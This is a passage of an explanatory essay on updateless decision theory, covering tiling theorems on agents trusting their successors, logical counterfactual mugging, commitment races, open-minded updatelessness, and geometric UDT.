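| Conditions only on those that do not depend on its output (TDT) | Takes one box | Refuses |

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* defines FDT as the first row and calls the second "updateful FDT", a variant its authors had not found in earlier work. They add that choosing a whole policy doesn't help an agent that still conditions on what it sees, because after "tails" every policy that pays costs $100.

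On the reading in the first row, FDT pays without needing to bind itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, but their argument covers only one case, an agent that has received a blackmail letter. The agent would not switch to causal decision theory just long enough to pay, because it reasons that a blackmailer would foresee the switch. In August 2024, Abram Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents avoid rewriting themselves.

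### When an agent trusts its successor

Seven months later, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched the first such theorems in *Understanding Trust*. They say that an agent at one moment *trusts* the agent at a later moment if the earlier agent would not prefer to modify the later one, given the opportunity. A set of properties *tiles* if the earlier agent trusts the later one with respect to every modification that could remove those properties. In this metaphor, an agent that persists over time is like a floor covered with identical tiles.

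Earlier work on tiling considered agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem implies, roughly, that a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent that relies on such a system cannot approve a successor that relies on the same one. Demski and colleagues avoid this problem by using agents that reason with probabilities.

Their first theorem concerns UDT1.1, the version that compares complete policies. Some policies include acts of self-modification. For each of these acts, they imagine a harmless lookalike, such as a robot that only pretends to solder its own circuits. Replacing every rewrite with its lookalike, and writing the responses it would have installed directly into the policy, gives the *effective policy*. The theorem assumes that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The proof is then short:

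1. Take any policy that includes a rewrite.
2. Its effective policy includes no rewrite and, by the assumption, is worth just as much.
3. So no policy with a rewrite can be better than every policy without one.

Before the toss in counterfactual mugging, for example, a UDT1.1 agent assigns a value of $4,950 to installing a program that pays. It assigns the same value to keeping its current code, because it will pay anyway, so it would give nothing for the rewrite. A TDT agent would give almost $4,950 for it.

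The assumption is a version of Yudkowsky's idea of a fair problem, but it allows counterfactual mugging without any argument about whether the agent "definitely faces" the choice. It seems to exclude Dai's tournament, where the other players respond to how an agent reasons, so a causal agent that defects earns more than a TDT agent that defects.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent chooses everything in one calculation, leaving no later decision for it to trust. They want a result that satisfies the *Vingean principle*, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff stated in 2013. Under this principle, an agent should be able to trust a successor whose particular choices it cannot predict. Dai's 2009 algorithm, UDT1.0, is a better candidate for such a result because it chooses one response at a time.

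But UDT1.0 can fail to coordinate its own responses, which sometimes gives it a good reason to rewrite itself. For example, in the coin game where it may settle for $10 instead of $20, it would rather choose $20 and force its other response to be $20 too.

The second theorem excludes such failures by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. UDT1.0 then never strictly prefers a rewrite, but only because the theorem assumes that the agent already judges its own choices correctly.

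The third theorem replaces this with narrower assumptions and has the agent reason about its own rule. Suppose that on Monday a UDT1.0 agent could force its Wednesday self to pay if it hears "tails".

1. Forcing the payment is worth the same as pretending to force it, supposing that the Wednesday self would pay anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
2. The agent may have a better act for Monday than pretending, and a better response for Wednesday than paying. The rewrite is therefore worth at most as much as the best pair of a Monday act and a Wednesday response.
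3. The agent assumes it would do at least as well if it knew only that its later self will give "whichever response belongs to the best pair", without knowing which response that is.
4. It is certain that this response is also the one with the highest expected utility when considered separately. This assumption rules out failures of coordination.
5. It is certain that its Wednesday self will give the response with the highest expected utility, because that self will also run UDT1.0. Supposing so adds nothing, and what remains is the value of the best Monday act that involves no rewrite.

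A TDT agent is equally certain which rule its Wednesday self will run, but it fails at the last step because that rule will use post-announcement probabilities.

The third theorem satisfies the Vingean principle, since the agent knows only the rule its later self will follow. However, each rewrite can change the response to only one observation and cannot force a further rewrite. A TDT agent replacing its whole program would change far more than that. Demski and colleagues expect to be able to relax this restriction considerably, though perhaps not completely for agents that learn, because an agent cannot learn all the consequences of a permanent change from finite experience.

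They also consider the third step too strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also needs an agent that can assign probabilities to its own probabilities, which causes further technical problems. The theorems rule out only a *strict* preference for rewriting, so an indifferent agent might still rewrite itself. Because the agent judges everything by its prior, it can trust its successor as fully with a foolish prior as with a sensible one.

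### When the coin is a digit of pi

These theorems assume a list of possible observations for a policy to respond to, but an agent can learn mathematics without observing anything. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin and treats an odd digit as tails. An agent that gives each case a probability of 0.5 should pay, but it may calculate the digit while working out its best policy. If the digit is odd, the agent then knows it has lost before it receives any input, so its policy has no observation to ignore.

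For a coin toss, an updateless agent can choose using the beliefs it had before the toss. A digit of pi has no equally obvious earlier moment, because the digit was always fixed and the agent only had to do enough arithmetic to learn it. The agent could choose using the beliefs it had after a millisecond of thought, a minute, or a day.

Demski (2015), in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, argues that an agent would want to preserve some of this ignorance. Sandy and the predictor bet on digits so distant that neither can guess them. The predictor can foresee whether Sandy will pay when she loses, and bets only if she will. Suppose she wins $12 on an even digit and loses $10 on an odd one, so each bet is worth $1 to her on average. She ignores her observations, as UDT requires, but improves her arithmetic whenever she can. Once someone works out that the digit is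 odd, she gives an even digit zero probability and refuses to pay. The predictor foresees this, so it never bets with her.

Sandy would therefore like to freeze her mathematical beliefs before each bet. But if she froze them permanently, she could never use anything she worked out later. Demski proposes treating the results of mathematical checks like observations. The agent starts with a crude random model of mathematics, in which any set of statements might prove contradictory. The chance of a contradiction is 25% at the first check and halves at each later one, for a total of 50%. The agent's policy specifies what to do after every possible series of results. When a check shows that the digit cannot be even, Sandy follows the branch of her policy for that result, but the other branch keeps its weight in the calculation that chose the policy.

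This is a version of Dai's urn in which the agent draws theorems instead of balls. Demski had not written out the algorithm, and he acknowledged that the random model would always be very rough.

A design can also easily make an agent ignorant of the wrong thing. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent built from algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them with further computation. The agent disregarded what it had learned about which logical theory it was in, but not about the results of computations. Any standard theory of arithmetic gives the same digits of pi, so the agent could be unsure which theory was right and still know it had lost a bet on one of those digits.

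Another approach is to have a small calculation with a strict time limit choose the policy, and to treat everything it cannot work out in time as an observation. The agent's behavior then depends on the time limit. A limit that is too short leaves the agent relying on very poor probabilities, while with one that is too long, the calculation computes the digit and selects a policy of refusing.

Demski and colleagues worry most about the poor early probabilities. They start from logical induction, a 2016 method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that is hard for a bettor with limited computing power to exploit. Before such a method has had time to run, its beliefs can be almost anything, so there is little reason to let them govern every later choice.

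A variant of counterfactual mugging shows what a better rule would do. The predictor's coin is biased, and the agent at first considers every degree of bias equally likely. The predictor tosses the coin several times as a demonstration before making the toss that counts.

- In one version, the predictor considers what the agent would do *after seeing these particular tosses*. The agent should then use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of tails is below 100/101. It would take 100 demonstration tosses, all tails, to make it refuse.
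- In the other version, the predictor considers what the agent would do after every series of tosses it might have seen, and pays in proportion to how often it would pay. A series with probability *s* then adds $5,000 × *s* to the value of a policy that pays after it, and costs at most $100 × *s*. The agent should pay whatever the demonstration showed.

An updateless agent thus uses evidence exactly where the predictor's reasoning takes it into account. Demski and colleagues want agents to treat mathematical knowledge the same way, so that an agent can set aside a terrible prior unless its situation rewards keeping it.

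Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to build such an agent. Since the agent's beliefs change as it thinks, they propose policies that respond to its entire belief state instead of a list of observations. But at any time a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement describing all of its later beliefs would be longer than any of those statements. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification, still unpublished, that may solve this problem. Demski and Martín Soto earlier produced a version of UDT that Demski and colleagues describe as "not a very good one". It has no tiling theorem, and they offer only conjectures about how to obtain one.

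### Committing before thinking

Choosing according to its earlier beliefs can help an agent even against an ordinary opponent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates this with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars.

Alice loses nothing if she shows a low card. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 each time she draws a high one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% every time and she loses only 25 cents. A UDT agent hides a low card, losing 25 cents in that hand, so that it loses less when it draws a high one. Demski and Garrabrant consider the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. They also point out that UDT makes sense only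 if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

Competition can leave an agent too little time for that. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Suppose Alice gets −10 if both dare, −1 if only she swerves, and 0 if only the other driver swerves. If the other driver can predict her, it is best for her to be someone who will certainly dare, because he will then swerve.

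But the other driver may have the same idea. *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 essay, describes the resulting race, in which "the first one to throw out their steering wheel wins". Agents that reason about consequences will want to commit as early as possible to influence others who are still learning about them. They also want to think first, but the race will make them commit sooner than they otherwise should, when they know less and reason less well. If both drivers commit to going straight, they crash, because neither can swerve after discovering what the other has done.

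The time limit on mathematical knowledge creates a similar danger. If a designer gives the policy calculation less time, the agent commits sooner and knows less about its rivals' commitments, so its rivals have more reason to give way. Every designer therefore has an incentive to shorten the calculation.

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto accepts that an agent which only wants to maximise expected value by its prior should be updateless. But he thinks such agents would probably do worse on average in complicated environments. They could remain stuck with a bad prior, or fail to coordinate because each keeps to a policy it chose without knowing about the others. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to coordinate and avoid commitment races, but Soto doubts that intelligence guarantees this. The theorems in *Understanding Trust* do not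 settle the dispute, since two agents could each trust their own successors completely and still fail to coordinate with each other.

### Letting the prior change

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers what an agent should do when it has committed to a policy and then thinks of a possibility that its prior left out. A *closed-minded* agent keeps its policy. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of the new possibility, and switches to the best policy under that prior.

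In their example, the other driver moves first, and Alice has planned to dare whatever he does. She expects him to foresee this and swerve, but he dares. It only then occurs to her that some drivers are crazy and dare regardless. If she is closed-minded, she also dares and may get −10. If she is open-minded, she decides what probability *c* she should have given to a crazy driver at the outset. By that prior, always daring is worth −10 × *c*, while swerving if he dares is worth −1, because a normal driver would foresee it and dare too. She therefore swerves if *c* is above 0.1.

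This is still far from ordinary updating. Suppose Alice settles on *c* = 0.05. Daring is worth −0.5, better than −1, so she keeps to her plan. But a normal driver who foresaw that plan would have swerved, so the driver in front of her must be crazy and she is about to crash. She accepts the crash for the same reason that a UDT agent pays after tails.

Open-mindedness can also make an agent exploitable. If Alice would choose *c* = 0.5 on thinking of crazy drivers, a normal driver can exploit this by daring, which makes her think of them and swerve. She then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues describe another version of the rule, under which the agent ignores new possibilities whenever considering them would let others exploit it. An agent following this version always dares in this game, which is worth −5 by Alice's revised prior. No rule can always follow the best policy by the revised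 prior and also always avoid exploitation, and Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version.

They list three reasons why an open-minded agent might rewrite itself to be closed-minded. Open-mindedness may take more computation, the agent may expect it to lead to beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or other agents may treat closed-minded agents differently. For instance, a fixed policy is easier to simulate, which can make it a more effective commitment. They leave a rigorous treatment to future work.

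An open-minded agent also needs a way to choose its new prior, and researchers have not settled on one. Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, an agent that thought one suspect three times as likely as another would keep that ratio after thinking of a third suspect. But a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. *Awareness revision and belief extension* tries to preserve the rule by first matching propositions in the new state of awareness to those in the old one, then extending the probabilities.

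The standard arguments about how to revise beliefs all support the same norms for responding to new evidence. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) finds that they support several different norms for responding to new possibilities, some of which seem too weak and others too strong. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows that one well-known method loses the usual guarantee that a learner's beliefs will converge on the truth, and modifies the method to preserve a version of that guarantee. For Alice, the choice of method could determine whether *c* is above or below 0.1.

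A commenter under *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that an agent's present beliefs should already match what it expects to believe later, so it cannot expect a revision to shift those beliefs in a particular direction. The reply was that open-minded agents need not violate this principle, and that Alice still has to decide what to do once a specific new hypothesis occurs to her.

### How long to keep paying

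Demski's 2024 defence of open-minded agents begins with a harder version of counterfactual mugging. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor returns every week to ask for another $100 on the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that the agent would pay. A UDT agent pays every week forever, because a long series of these payments has the same structure as a single one. Demski suspects that many people would start to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and sooner if the predictor had used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

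Demski also imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward agents whose policy is to update. Like an agent that once expected to meet No-mega, this agent may refuse every counterfactual mugging on Earth, however much it learns about Earth. Agents need broad priors to learn what world they are in, and a broad prior contains many such worlds. He concludes that it is "somewhat imaginary" to claim that UDT solves counterfactual mugging, since a realistic agent must first learn that it faces that problem.

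One remedy he considers is for the agent to update on everything after a delay. With a delay of 52 weeks, the agent would pay $5,200 and then stop if the coin landed tails, and would have received $520,000 if it landed heads. It would still pay for each new coin, because it would not yet have updated on the result.

The best objection, raised by a sceptic Demski invents for the essay, is that an agent that updates after a delay has a reason to rewrite itself before the delay ends. In the first week, the agent still values each payment after the first year at $4,950, the same as the earlier ones, so it would remove the delayed update if it could. The sceptic adds that UDT departs from the best action in the agent's actual situation only when the agent's prior gives it good reason to, and that an agent has nothing better to trust than its own prior.

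Demski replies that a reason supplied by a prior may not be a good one. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same of her own later beliefs. The sceptic answers that she could treat those beliefs as another observation for her policy to respond to. This is possible in principle, but it raises the same difficulty again, that a description of her later beliefs may be too large for her earlier ones to include.

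Demski then supposes we are building a UDT agent with exactly the right goals and have narrowed our own prior down to two candidates. If the agent gives each a weight of one half forever, it may cause something that is catastrophic according to the correct prior. We would want it to find out which candidate is correct and use it. Demski argues that we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior to use. In a comment on the essay, a co-author of the original proposal said that they too had meant to allow revisions of this kind, made by reflecting on how to set a prior as well as by thinking of new possibilities.

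The theorems of 2025 weaken one of Demski's replies to the sceptic, that no tiling result for UDT existed. They don't affect his main argument, because they take the agent's prior as given. By May 2026, LessWrong's page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* still described UDT as failing to learn in some senses. The only later post it listed was Demski's *Geometric UDT*, from November 2025.

The 2024 essay also suggests a way to limit the payments without updating on the coin. The possible worlds would bargain over a policy, so that none had to make unlimited sacrifices for another. Demski admits that this is hard to apply to a single mugging, because the tails world only loses and has no reason to agree. He wonders whether it would help to use a geometric average, which multiplies the results in different worlds instead of adding them.

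Suppose the agent has $1,000 in each world and pays *n* times. The product of its final wealth in the two worlds is

($1,000 − $100 × *n*) × ($1,000 + $10,000 × *n*)

which is largest at *n* = 5. The agent pays for five weeks and then stops, although it still gives heads and tails equal weight. It would have chosen the same plan before the toss, so it has no reason to rewrite itself. However, an ordinary UDT agent would follow the same plan if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. In this example, then, the limit on payments could come from how much the agent values money, without any change to its decision rule.
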